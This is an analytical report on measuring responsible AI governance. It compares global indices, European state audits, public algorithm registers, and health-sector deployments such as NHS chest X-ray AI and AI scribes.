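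*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a set of slides on the results, details the index's three pillars. The first, AI policy, has 17 indicators, including human oversight, children's rights, impact assessments and access to redress. For each one, researchers look for frameworks, such as laws, strategies and guidelines, and for government initiatives. The second pillar covers the work of civil society organisations, and the third covers background conditions such as the rule of law and data protection. The index penalises countries where researchers find unacceptably risky uses of AI. Its 68,138 data points describe only 376 frameworks, 827 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives.

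The average score in the second edition is about 35 out of 100, according to the Center's press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Norway has the highest score, 74.66, and the African average is 22. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

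These percentages apply only where a framework exists. According to the slides, frameworks cover 42% of all combinations of country and policy topic. If 55% of those show implementation, then about 23% of all combinations have both a framework and evidence of implementation (0.42 × 0.55). A further 19% have a framework but no such evidence, and 58% have no framework. An absence of policy is therefore more common in the index than a gap between policy and practice.

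An agency that publishes little can also appear to do little, which may explain part of the lower rate in the Global South. Even a local expert, who can find documents that a foreign researcher would miss, cannot find work that an agency never wrote down.

The Center's definition of "implementation" covers institutions, oversight mechanisms, programmes, standards, monitoring systems, budgets and consultations. These come between a strategy and its daily use, and some are necessary for a safeguard to work, but none shows that a nurse, for example, can overrule a triage tool. An oversight board that never rejects a system could count as implementation, so countries may get credit in the index for symbolic compliance.

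Some topics are also easier to document than others. Researchers found evidence of implementation for 65.52% of African frameworks on labour and skills but only 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. Fairness in a public agency is harder to show than a training course, which has a start date and a list of participants. The percentages are less precise than their two decimal places suggest, because they could come from counts as small as 19 out of 29 and 9 out of 44.

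Nigeria, the highest-ranked African country, shows what kinds of measures earn credit. It scores 45.93, slightly more than Singapore's 45.21. The Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) lists the strengths that the Center identified there, including a strategy that commits the country to AI literacy and teacher training, a national skills programme, and a 2023 law that requires parental consent for processing children's data. The same law prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing. These measures are substantial, and the law gives a pupil's family rights they can enforce, but the measures do not show how any AI system in a Nigerian school treats its pupils.

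### Rules for government's own systems

Public services are the weakest of the index's five areas. The policy indicators for this area are public-sector skills, disclosure of government algorithms and public procurement, so the result mainly reflects rules and programmes for the government's own use of AI. The index does not rate hospitals or schools.

The index's most useful result for studying the gap between policy and practice is on disclosure. About 58% of countries have a framework on transparency and explainability, but only 18%, or about 24 countries, require disclosure of government AI systems. Without disclosure, a patient may not know that a hospital uses a triage tool, and a researcher cannot easily check whether anyone has audited it.

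The penalty for unacceptable uses is the measure that comes closest to assessing AI systems in operation. Researchers found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries. In Africa, they documented unacceptable-risk uses in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. This evidence deserves more weight than a strategy's wording because it concerns what governments do. But researchers depend on journalists, courts and campaigners to expose misuse, so the measure probably favours secretive governments, and a country with no penalty may still have misused AI.

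### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The first edition covered 138 countries, and its release, *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), listed the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States as the top five. In 2026 the top five were Norway, Italy, Ireland, France and the Netherlands. The Center had changed the method, so the two rankings do not establish that the United States slipped or that Norway improved. In *The Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) used three dimensions, whereas the second edition uses five and distinguishes more sharply between having a framework and implementing it.

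Scores shifted between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 Georgia ranked 60th with 17.83 points, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024). The same score in 2026 would be below the average for Africa, the region with the lowest average. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* (2026) reports that Jordan ranked 49th with 40.46 points. If a country's score has doubled since 2024, the increase might reflect the new method rather than new protections.

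Counts of frameworks are a better basis for comparison. Between the editions, the average number of topics that a country's frameworks cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4, although the Global Center on AI Governance reports the changes as growth of 88% in the South and 35% in the North, which suggests that the South is catching up. Most of the South's growth is also in unenforceable "soft law", and 78% of framework cases there are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North.

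The number of countries whose frameworks address gender rose from 24 to 55, but researchers found evidence of implementation in only 24 of the 55. In 2024, 39% of countries had a national AI strategy. In 2026, 54% had "a national AI policy or equivalent framework", a wider category that may account for part of the increase. The 55% implementation rate cannot be compared directly with an earlier figure because the stricter distinction was new in 2026. The two editions therefore show that governments have adopted more frameworks, but not whether they have become better at following them.

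### Adoption is a different quantity

"Practice" can also mean how much public servants use AI. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which Google sponsored, uses a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries to score each country on enthusiasm, education, "enablement" (access to approved tools), "empowerment" (clear rules and support from leaders) and "embedding" (how far AI is part of everyday systems). It found that 74% of respondents use AI. Its "advanced adopters" are Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India, and it classes Germany, France and Japan as "cautious".

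France and Germany, two of the cautious adopters, rank fourth and sixth in the world on the Global Index on Responsible AI. These results are compatible because the adoption index measures use and the conditions for it, while the Global Index measures mostly rules and programmes. Adoption can be high where a safeguard is missing, as in a hospital whose staff use an unaudited triage tool every day.

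Some of Public First's questions concern safeguards. In Singapore, 73% of public servants are clear about what they can and cannot use AI for, and 79% understand what data they can share. But all five indicators describe the worker who uses the tool, not the patient or pupil affected by it. Enthusiasm raises a country's score, although good human oversight sometimes depends on sceptical staff.

The survey also shows that AI use can grow faster than employers' control over it. Where approved tools and support were lacking, 64% of enthusiastic AI users reported using personal logins, and 70% reported using AI for work without their manager's knowledge. Public First recommends giving staff faster access to approved tools, including cloud products, and working with technology companies on training. Google sells such products, so the recommendations warrant more caution than the survey figures.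 Access to approved tools may well reduce unapproved use, but it does not by itself make a tool fair or give a patient a way to challenge its result.

### How far the indices agree

The AI-Family Integration Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI rank countries differently, which suggests that they measure different things. Nine countries appear in both the first index and the published rankings of the second. Among these nine, Singapore comes first on the AI-Family Integration Index's practice score and eighth on the Global Index, while Brazil comes last on the practice score and fourth on the Global Index.

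Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. The squared differences between each country's two ranks add up to 146. With nine countries, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 146)/(9 × 80), or about −0.2. A value this close to zero, from so few countries, does not suggest a real negative relationship. The indices also have different aims, since Mahajan's measures readiness for AI in family life and the Center's measures responsible governance. Even so, nobody can reasonably cite both as measures of how well governments honour human-centred values.

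Indices with much closer aims also produce different rankings. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US research group, ranks national policies and practices against democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest. Of these, only the Netherlands is in the Global Index's top five for 2026. South Korea scores 47.69 in that index, about 27 points behind Norway. The difference in dates may explain some of this, but a government can still choose to cite the index that ranks it higher.

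Closer agreement between the indices would not prove them accurate either, because some reuse others' data. Mahajan adapted data from two earlier AI indices, and EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* reports that other global indices have incorporated results from its first edition. An error in one index can therefore reappear in another and look like confirmation.

The evidence behind a country's score is often more useful than the score itself. The Global Center publishes its evidence as open data, so a researcher can look up whether a government has adopted a framework on human oversight, whether the framework is binding and what the government has done about it. Checking whether a particular hospital or school follows the framework still requires records of the systems it uses.

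## What state auditors and public registers show

State auditors can demand records that the makers of an index never see. A supreme audit institution is a country's independent auditor of government, such as a national audit office or a court of audit. The law usually lets its staff read unpublished files, question officials and trace public money. If a researcher compiling an index can't find out whether a hospital audited its system for bias, they have to write "unknown", but an auditor can ask for the report and, if there is none, record that the safeguard is missing.

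Not every audit uses these powers fully. Some auditors check files against the law or a technical standard, while others send a questionnaire and summarise the replies. A lack of technical skill also limits audits. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, which draws on consultations with 15 audit institutions, lists limited in-house expertise among the obstacles to auditors' own use of AI. An audit office without that expertise can read the contract for a triage tool but may be unable to test the tool.

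### Twelve governments and nine topics

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) compares how well prepared 12 governments are for AI. EUROSAI is the European organisation of supreme audit institutions. The audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland carried out the work from May 2024 to December 2025. The Israeli State Comptroller's office (SAI Israel, 2026) coordinated the project and announced the final report on 30 March 2026.

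The audit offices chose nine topics by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, digital maturity, information security, government projects, human capital and language processing. They expanded these into more than 92 questions with yes-or-no, numeric or free-text answers. Each office gathered the answers for its own country, and the project team grouped the free-text answers under common headings.

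The report gives most results as percentages. The table gives the most relevant ones as counts, because no question had more than 12 answers.

| What governments reported | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A body that oversees AI rules | 100% | 9 of 9 |
| Published guidelines on AI | 50% | 5 of 10 |
| Guidelines or rules on ethical concerns such as bias and privacy | 75% | 6 of 8 |
| A compulsory bias audit before deployment | 22% | 2 of 9 |
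| Compulsory cybersecurity protocols and training for AI staff | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| A mechanism for evaluating the results of AI projects | 44% | 4 of 9 |
| Efficiency among the measures of success | 83% | 5 of 6 |
| Accuracy among the measures of success | 33% | 2 of 6 |
| Service quality among the measures of success | 33% | 2 of 6 |
| Productivity gains from AI | 78% | 7 of 9 |

Six governments have ethics guidelines but only two require a bias audit, so at least four have told their officials to care about bias without reporting any duty to test for it. Eight of ten said their plans refer to all five of the OECD's value-based principles, which include fairness, but a government can endorse fairness without promising an audit. In most of these countries, then, the evidence shows that the ministry has not yet turned fairness into a safeguard that an inspector could check, not that it broke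 a specific promise.

When the auditors asked governments how they deal with ethical risks, only one of the six that answered named explicit human oversight of decisions. This was a free-text question, so the other five may have such oversight but not have mentioned it. Still, human control is among the most common promises in AI strategies, so officials describing their safeguards might be expected to mention it.

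Seven governments reported that AI had made the public sector more productive, but only four reported a mechanism for evaluating AI projects. At least three therefore claimed gains without reporting any systematic way to measure them. Governments that do measure results mostly track time saved, workload and use of resources. A triage tool could do well on all three measures and still prioritise the wrong patients.

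The audit also covers some fields better than others. All eight governments that listed their AI projects by sector had completed or ongoing projects in finance and the economy. Five had projects in labour, welfare and social services, four had projects in health, and four had projects in education.

### How far the counts can be trusted

With nine answers, each government accounts for 11 percentage points, and different governments answered different questions. Even so, ethics guidelines are more common than compulsory bias audits among these 12 governments, whatever the missing answers are. Three countries are missing from the count on bias audits, and if all three required them, the total would be five of 12. Four are missing from the count on ethics guidelines, and if none of them had any, the total would still be six of 12.

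The contrast between efficiency and accuracy fails the same test, because only six governments named their measures of success and answers from the other six could reverse the result. The shortage of AI experts is the least doubtful finding. All nine governments that answered reported one, although the question was about experts in industry, not the civil service. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) identifies this shortage and unresolved security issues as the obstacles to governments' ambitions.

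The published figures also contain inconsistencies. The chart on evaluation mechanisms reports 44% but gives the number of responses as six, which cannot produce that percentage. The only count that fits is four of nine. Eight governments described the principles in their published frameworks, although only five of ten had said they had published guidelines. The 58% of countries counted as having a dedicated AI strategy include Albania, which was still drafting its own.

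A more basic limit is that governments reported much of the evidence about themselves. A government can answer "yes" on ethics guidelines that nobody follows, or "no" on compulsory bias audits that hospitals carry out voluntarily. The auditors also asked how many government AI projects had undergone a formal assessment of ethical risks, which would have come much closer to measuring practice, but the main chapters of the report give no figure. EUROSAI concludes that governments often commit to ethics in their frameworks but do not consistently test for it during development and use.

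The 12 countries are not a random sample either, because their audit offices chose to take part. The group does not include Germany, the United Kingdom or the Nordic countries. Each country counts equally, so North Macedonia has as much weight as France.

### Inside individual governments

Several of the audit offices also published national reports, which EUROSAI summarises. These reports are more informative than the joint figures because the auditors could ask public bodies what they had done and why.

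Lithuania's auditors found the clearest evidence of missing safeguards. They questioned 163 public bodies and collected details from 22 that were carrying out AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 did not identify or assess the risks of AI. None had carried out an impact assessment or written a plan to reduce the risks. One recorded where its data came from, and five had set requirements for data quality. Some bodies told the auditors they saw no need for such data controls, and others said existing legislation already governed their data. The data controls come from a voluntary international standard for managing AI, so a body without them has not necessarily broken a rule. But a body that has never assessed the risks of its system is unlikely to know whether the system treats people fairly.

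Nineteen of the 22 bodies lacked national guidance on methods. The economy ministry, which is responsible for AI policy, wants to avoid over-regulation, so it plans to regulate only what the EU's AI Act requires and to propose more if needed. The auditors recommended that the ministry write practical guidance. Their office publishes progress on each recommendation as open data, so anyone can check whether the ministry acted, which can help tell a lag from a breach.

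Lithuania has no AI strategy in force, so these failings do not breach one. Salo-Pöntinen and Saariluoma included its 2019 strategy in their comparison of twelve, but the government never formally adopted it, and the planning documents for 2021–2030 did not include its provisions. Comparing the 22 projects with the 2019 text would therefore show a gap between practice and a document that bound nobody. Other commitments, including those in EU law, may still apply.

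Latvia's auditors surveyed 119 state institutions, and 83 replied. Among those that used AI or planned to, 23 (62%) had assessed the risk of bias and other ethical problems or were planning to do so. This figure combines finished and planned assessments, so it cannot be compared with Lithuania's zero. In the same survey, 69% of institutions had no guidelines on the use of AI, and 55% had no clear plan for using it.

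In Estonia, the main problem was that few AI systems had been put into use. The auditors surveyed 58 public bodies, and 48 replied. Twenty of these bodies had created AI systems, but fewer than 30 systems were in active use. The auditors judged that most of the systems were still in testing and did not yet offer significant savings, better services or faster decisions. Estonia's authorities are at a fairly similar level to those of the other participants, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026).

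Estonia has had national AI strategies since 2019, but the responsible ministry had not produced any reports on how it had carried them out. One promised step was a plan for shared AI infrastructure, due in September 2023. The next strategy postponed it by a year, and the plan still did not exist when the auditors reported in May 2025. Openly postponing the plan suggests that it was only delayed, but missing the second deadline too, without any progress report, makes that explanation less convincing.

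North Macedonia's state auditors found that a state innovation fund supported 48 projects with AI elements between 2018 and 2023, worth about €6.1 million in total, and that none of them reached the public sector. The government did launch a digital assistant, ADA, in 2023 to give investors information, at a cost of €150,000. It no longer works, partly because the government did not renew its maintenance contract. An index that credited the launch in 2023 would soon have been out of date.

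Israel's State Comptroller compared the budget for the government's AI programme with signed agreements. The government had approved about 550 million shekels for the first phase, from 2021 to 2023, and had committed about 220 million (40%) by the end of that period. For high-performance computing, it had committed 30 million out of 270 million (11%). The innovation and justice ministries had also drafted principles for the responsible use of AI, but the government had not approved them when the audit ended.

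France's Court of Auditors credited the second phase of the national AI strategy with better research, more AI companies and a rise from 13th to 5th place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. But it found that the state had neglected AI in its own services over the same period, and that public administration was generally lagging behind, despite isolated initiatives. Essential projects for schools and universities, it found, had yet to be designed.

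### How a system gets onto a register

An algorithm register is a public list that describes each algorithmic system a government uses. Unlike an audit, which describes a government at one moment, a register is supposed to stay up to date. Outsiders can directly test the government's promise of transparency by comparing the register with the systems they know to be in use.

In the United Kingdom, public bodies write the entries themselves, following a common template. The *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines an "algorithmic tool" broadly, as a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to support or solve a specific problem. Tools count whether the body built or bought them. A team whose tool is in scope fills in a spreadsheet with two tiers. The first tier is a plain-language account for the public and the second gives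 details for experts, according to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a summary of the policy by Colombia's Universidad de los Andes. The government's own page, also titled *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021), tells teams to complete every section and email the file to a central team for publication.

Readers can search the *Algorithmic transparency records* by organisation, function (such as health, education or social protection), type of technology and phase. The phases run from "pre-deployment" through pilots to "production" and "retired", so a published record does not always describe a deployed system.

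According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records cover the training data, the underlying technology and risk management. The body that owns the tool supplies all of this information. If a hospital wrote in such a record that nurses review every result from its triage tool, that would not prove that they do, but an auditor, a journalist or a patient's lawyer could check that specific claim against the logs.

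Australia requires less of its government agencies, which must publish a statement about their use of AI as a whole. This requirement took effect in February 2025. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported that many departments and agencies had failed to make their statements easy to find or informative. A statement that is both vague and hard to find meets the requirement only symbolically.

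### How many systems the registers miss

A register's coverage is the share of all AI systems in use that it lists. The total number in use is usually the harder figure to obtain. In Lithuania, 13 of the 14 ministries answered the auditors' question, and all 13 said they did not collect data on AI in the information systems they manage. Only five of the ten governments that answered EUROSAI had surveyed AI use across their sectors.

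In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they named 433. At the time, the public algorithm register listed only 5% of these, or about 22, though some of the rest were experiments that may not have belonged on it yet.

Estonia's list, by contrast, included too much. The ministry's website named more than 130 AI systems, with health the largest category, but nobody had updated it for two to three years. It still included systems that public bodies had stopped using, and specialists told the auditors that several entries were not AI. The auditors counted fewer than 30 active systems, but they covered a somewhat different set of organisations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a long list does not prove wide use, and a government that wants to look advanced has a reason to leave old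 entries on it.

The British government published the first version of its register's standard in November 2021 and the first six records after pilots in 2022, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that the register had 125 records by April 2026. Publication became compulsory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers). The government also promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools its departments had identified by March of that year, and the article reports that it did.

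The government appears to have kept this commitment, which had a date and a checkable result. The article is a friendly source, however, since it includes an invitation to other governments to seek help from the centres that reviewed the standard with the British science ministry. The promise covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, so keeping it does not show how many they overlooked. The tools also had to fall within the scope of the rules and exist in March 2025. The promise left out the public bodies attached to departments, although the duty to publish applies to many of them.

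The *Algorithmic transparency records* can be filtered by 37 organisations, including NHS England, the Department for Education, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, Social Care Wales and nine local councils. None is an individual hospital, school or care home, which is the larger omission for patients, pupils and people in care. A national body may well describe a tool that hospitals use, but a patient still cannot look up her own hospital to see whether it has a triage tool, who checks the results and whether anybody has tested it for bias.

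In September 2026, the digital rights group Open Rights Group complained in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* that the public is "kept in the dark" about how AI systems affect people. It cited about 1,500 public AI contracts worth a total of £3.35 billion. That is twelve times the number of records in the register, but the records cover tools, and one tool can involve several contracts. Some contracts also buy computing power or advice. The comparison suggests that a lot of activity is outside the register, but it doesn't show how much of that activity should be included.

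The science ministry and a Montreal-based AI centre commissioned outside feedback on the standard, and in spring 2026 the government was considering the resulting recommendations. It was also studying how public bodies use the process and how much they can disclose without helping attackers. Security is a fair reason to withhold some technical details, but a weaker reason to hide that a tool exists or that a person can appeal against its result.

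Outsiders can make a government's list more useful by compiling their own. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a comparison of registers by an international partnership on AI, includes lists that universities and civil society organisations publish alongside official ones. Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many systems both have missed. Suppose a ministry lists 100 systems, researchers find 50 from contracts and news reports, and 20 appear on both lists. The ministry has listed 20 of the researchers' 50, or 40%. If the researchers' finds are typical of all systems, the ministry's 100 are also about 40% of the total, which would be around 250. But journalists tend to notice controversial systems and officials may prefer to list harmless ones, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Even so, the 30 systems that only the researchers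 found would give an auditor specific records to ask for.

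## Health: commitments and deployed systems

Algorithm registers seldom list individual hospitals, so most evidence about AI in health comes from clinical trials, programme evaluations and surveys of governments. Some of this evidence lets readers directly compare what a health ministry promised with what patients received.

### What health ministries promise

Ireland's government launched AI for Care, its first national strategy for AI in health and social care, on 11 March 2026. The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, lists six guiding principles in *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare* (2026). AI should serve patients' needs, with "meaningful engagement of patients and the public". Its use should be open and explainable. Clinical judgement should remain central, with AI supporting staff but not replacing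 them. The HSE also commits to strong oversight, to learning from the experience of patients and staff, and to "Proven Benefit", which means concentrating on uses that bring measurable improvements.

In *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*, Ireland’s Department of Health promised fair access to AI-enabled services, continuous public engagement and note-taking tools that cut documentation time by up to 40%. The minister stressed "mandatory human oversight" at the launch.

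The "Proven Benefit" principle is less specific than the promise of human oversight. The HSE's wording does not specify who must prove the benefit, or whether it must be proven before a hospital starts using the tool.

It is too early to judge most of this, but the government has kept one promise. HIQA, the body that sets standards for Irish health and social care, has published the national guidance on the safe use of AI that the department had announced. Another promise is in dispute. Within days of the launch, health unions complained that the HSE had "ploughed ahead" without properly consulting workers (*Health unions say HSE has 'ploughed ahead' with AI strategy*, The Irish Times, 2026). The HSE's technology chief says it developed the strategy with patients and other stakeholders. Ward (2026), in *Strategy meets reality*, writes that the strategy draws on the recommendations of a citizens'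 jury, although he is a partner at EY, a consultancy with a health technology practice. Both sides may be right, since a citizens' jury does not represent health workers.

France has put two of these commitments into law. Under its 2021 bioethics law, health professionals must tell patients when they use AI, and a human must oversee any AI involved in a decision. According to the OECD's *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), France is the only one of the organisation's 38 members with national legislation specific to AI in health.

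The OECD compared the seven national strategies or action plans for health AI that its members had published by spring 2026. The table groups the countries by how fully their documents cover four of the 18 components the OECD looked for.

| Component | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' rights and trust | All seven | None | None |
| Ethical and trustworthy AI | All seven | None | None |
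| Transparent communication | Finland, France, Ireland, Norway, Spain | United States | Korea |
| Continuous assessment of systems in use | France | Ireland, Spain | Finland, Korea, Norway, United States |

All seven governments promise to respect people's rights, but only France fully commits to checking systems after hospitals have introduced them. The categories are broad, and a government may have made this commitment in another document. Even so, a ministry that does not plan to assess its systems will struggle to show that it has kept its other promises.

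### How many governments have made such promises

The OECD reports in its summary that 58% of its members have made progress on strategies. This figure is the average for five kinds of document: health AI strategies (18%), general AI strategies that mention health (71%), and strategies for cloud computing (66%), data exchange (71%) and digital security (63%) in health. The last three need not mention AI. Only seven countries (18%) have a strategy for AI in health. Another 12 have published guidance or principles but have no strategy.

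The 41% for public engagement is also an average. Fifteen countries have a national initiative to help the public understand health AI, and 16 have a public assembly or similar forum on its design. Ireland has such a forum but no such initiative. Seven countries have a national body that oversees AI in health, and 11 have a national approach to teaching health workers about it.

Fewer countries have plans for wider use. Nine have adapted health technology assessment, the process for judging whether a treatment or device is worth paying for, to cover AI. Four have updated their purchasing rules. Every member uses AI somewhere in health administration, but only 10% of medical imaging applications are used nationally. The OECD concludes that the value of AI will be limited without plans for adopting it and expanding its use.

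The World Health Organization's European office surveyed its 53 member states in Europe and Central Asia, and 50 responded. According to WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), four (8%) had a national strategy for health AI and seven were developing one. Only 8% had liability standards, which determine who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake or causes harm. Yet 64% were using AI to assist diagnosis, and half had introduced chatbots for patients. About half had chosen priority areas for AI in health, but only a quarter had allocated money to them.

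Training is also uncommon. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, the office's director, Kluge (2026), reported that one country in five teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify and one in four trains them at work. Almost 40% of countries have no ethical guidance on AI in health.

Kluge calls the distance between deployment and governance the defining challenge of AI in health. This differs from a gap between policy and practice, because a government with no health AI strategy may have made no specific promise to break. General promises can still apply, since 27 OECD members mention health in their national AI strategies. Kluge's figures are also becoming outdated. He quoted the 8% in July 2026, but *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), dates the answers from EU countries to between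 June 2024 and March 2025. The OECD's more recent list includes five countries in the WHO's European region.

### Chest X-rays in England

In July 2023 the British government announced £21 million to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, the NHS organisations that run general hospitals. It hoped to speed up diagnosis, reduce backlogs and ease pressure on staff. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of the 12 regional networks that chose the tools. The researchers interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

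The programme's leaders expected the first hospitals to start using the tools in December 2023, but none did until May 2024. The tools were working in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. Eighteen months after the planned start, about a third of the trusts were still not using them. The steady rise suggests that the gap was a delay, and the trusts seem to have largely caught up. In June 2026, Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reported that half of England's trusts had the technology, which is roughly the original target if the figure refers to acute trusts.

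The networks required staff to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI result, and trainers told them that their own interpretation took precedence. Reading the scan first reduces the risk that a tired radiologist will simply agree with the software. But many of the tools also sort the queue before anyone has read the scans, moving those that look urgent to the front. The rule therefore does not protect a patient whose X-ray the software wrongly places at the back.

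The safeguard for fairness was weaker. Every network had to consider equity when it chose a supplier, but interviewees said this generally did not change the choice, and some called it "box-ticking". This is evidence of symbolic compliance, but it is not conclusive because the bidders may have been equally good on equity. A bias audit of each tool on the hospital's own patients would be a stronger test.

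The networks also differed on what to tell patients. Four planned to use posters, leaflets or media, one was considering contacting patients directly, one would explain only if a patient asked, and two had no plans to tell patients. No formal rule required the networks to tell patients, so these two broke no specific promise, although not telling patients could have been illegal in France.

The tools arrived too late for the researchers to study their daily use, costs or effect on patients. A second phase of the research, described in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers these questions.

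Researchers at five English trusts have answered one of them in a separate trial, LungIMPACT. They tested whether patients with lung cancer get a diagnosis sooner when AI moves abnormal X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 patients with lung cancer. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it, reports that the median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Patients did not start treatment any sooner, and their cancers were at similar stages. The delays came later, while patients waited for CT scans, clinic appointments and meetings of specialists.

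This result applies only to sorting the queue. In 53 patients with cancer, the AI had flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported nothing abnormal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal. Acting on the AI's flags might have helped some of the 53, but the software and the radiologists disagreed on about 28,000 X-rays in total, and many of the extra flags would have been false alarms.

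Less than three months after UCLH announced the result, the government pledged £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029. The health secretary said the tools were already "cutting waiting times". The government supported this with early data showing that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". The two figures may cover different kinds of cases, and neither measures when patients receive a diagnosis. The government also said the faster analysis should help more patients start treatment within 62 days of referral, although the trial had found no improvement in the time to treatment.

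The government may have good reasons to go ahead, such as better detection or relief for overworked radiologists. But evaluation is a safeguard only if a disappointing result can change the plan. If ministers did not revise the plan or its stated aims in response to the trial, the evaluation comes close to symbolic compliance. It is not clear from the public statements how ministers weighed the trial.

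### AI note-taking in England

AI "scribes", which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note for the patient's record. In June 2025 NHS England, the body that runs England's health service, warned that products which did not meet its standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. It ordered NHS organisations to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not comply, Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports.

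Standards already existed: according to the Surrey and Sussex LMCs, committees that represent local family doctors, a product that summarises consultations needed at least the lowest class of medical device registration. The provider also had to assess the risks to patients' safety and data before using it. Where staff skipped these steps, the gap between policy and practice was a missing safeguard. Much of this was probably also shadow use, but not necessarily all of it, because a family doctor who owns the practice can approve a product that NHS England would reject. NHS England did not say how many clinicians were involved, so "widely" is the only indication of scale.

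NHS England's response counts in its favour. In January 2026 it published a registry of 19 AI scribe suppliers, which must meet standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). Staff must tell patients at the start of each consultation that they are using a scribe and give them a clear chance to object, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains. Clinicians must also check each note before adding it to the record, because scribes sometimes make mistakes, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

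Two weaknesses remain. Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, so a listing records the company's own claims rather than independent test results. The safeguard against errors also depends on busy clinicians reading notes carefully. NHS England says scribes could save up to two or three minutes per patient, but a clinician who saves all of that time by skimming the note provides little oversight.

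NHS England has also encouraged wide use of the technology before finishing its guidance on how to evaluate and monitor it, which it planned to publish during 2026 and 2027. Some evidence comes from an evaluation led by Great Ormond Street Hospital. According to the website Concordance, the evaluation covered more than 17,000 patient encounters at nine London sites between May 2024 and April 2025. However, it tested only one product, and the registry has 19 suppliers.

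### Local testing in US hospitals

US hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which inpatients are likely to deteriorate. A model that works well in one hospital may perform worse in another with different patients or record-keeping habits, so each hospital needs to test it on its own data. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these hospitals, 61% had tested their models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

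More than half of the hospitals that used such models did not report testing them for bias on their own patients. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals thus had less protection. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers and did not measure how thorough their tests were. The figures may also have changed since 2023.

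It is less clear whether this is a gap between policy and practice. Most US hospitals are not government bodies, and the federal strategy for health AI dates from 2025, after the survey. In that strategy the government promises trustworthy AI, but the OECD reads it as not including continuous assessment of systems in use. The survey is good evidence that many hospitals lacked a safeguard, but weaker evidence that the government had promised it.

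### A screening tool in Germany and a chatbot in England

In *Trustworthy AI in Health*, a July 2026 brief for the Global Health Hub Germany, a network of people and institutions in the field, Colbert, Druga and colleagues judged two systems against FUTURE-AI, a set of criteria that international experts agreed on. Its six headings include fairness, traceability (whether outsiders can follow how a system was built and monitored) and explainability.

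The first system, Vara, reads mammograms in Germany's national breast screening programme, which invites about 14 million women aged 50 to 75. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. Vara classifies the image as normal or abnormal and highlights suspicious areas, but the radiologist makes the final decision. In an observational study from 2021 to 2023, screening with Vara detected more cancers than standard double reading, although the software also missed some.

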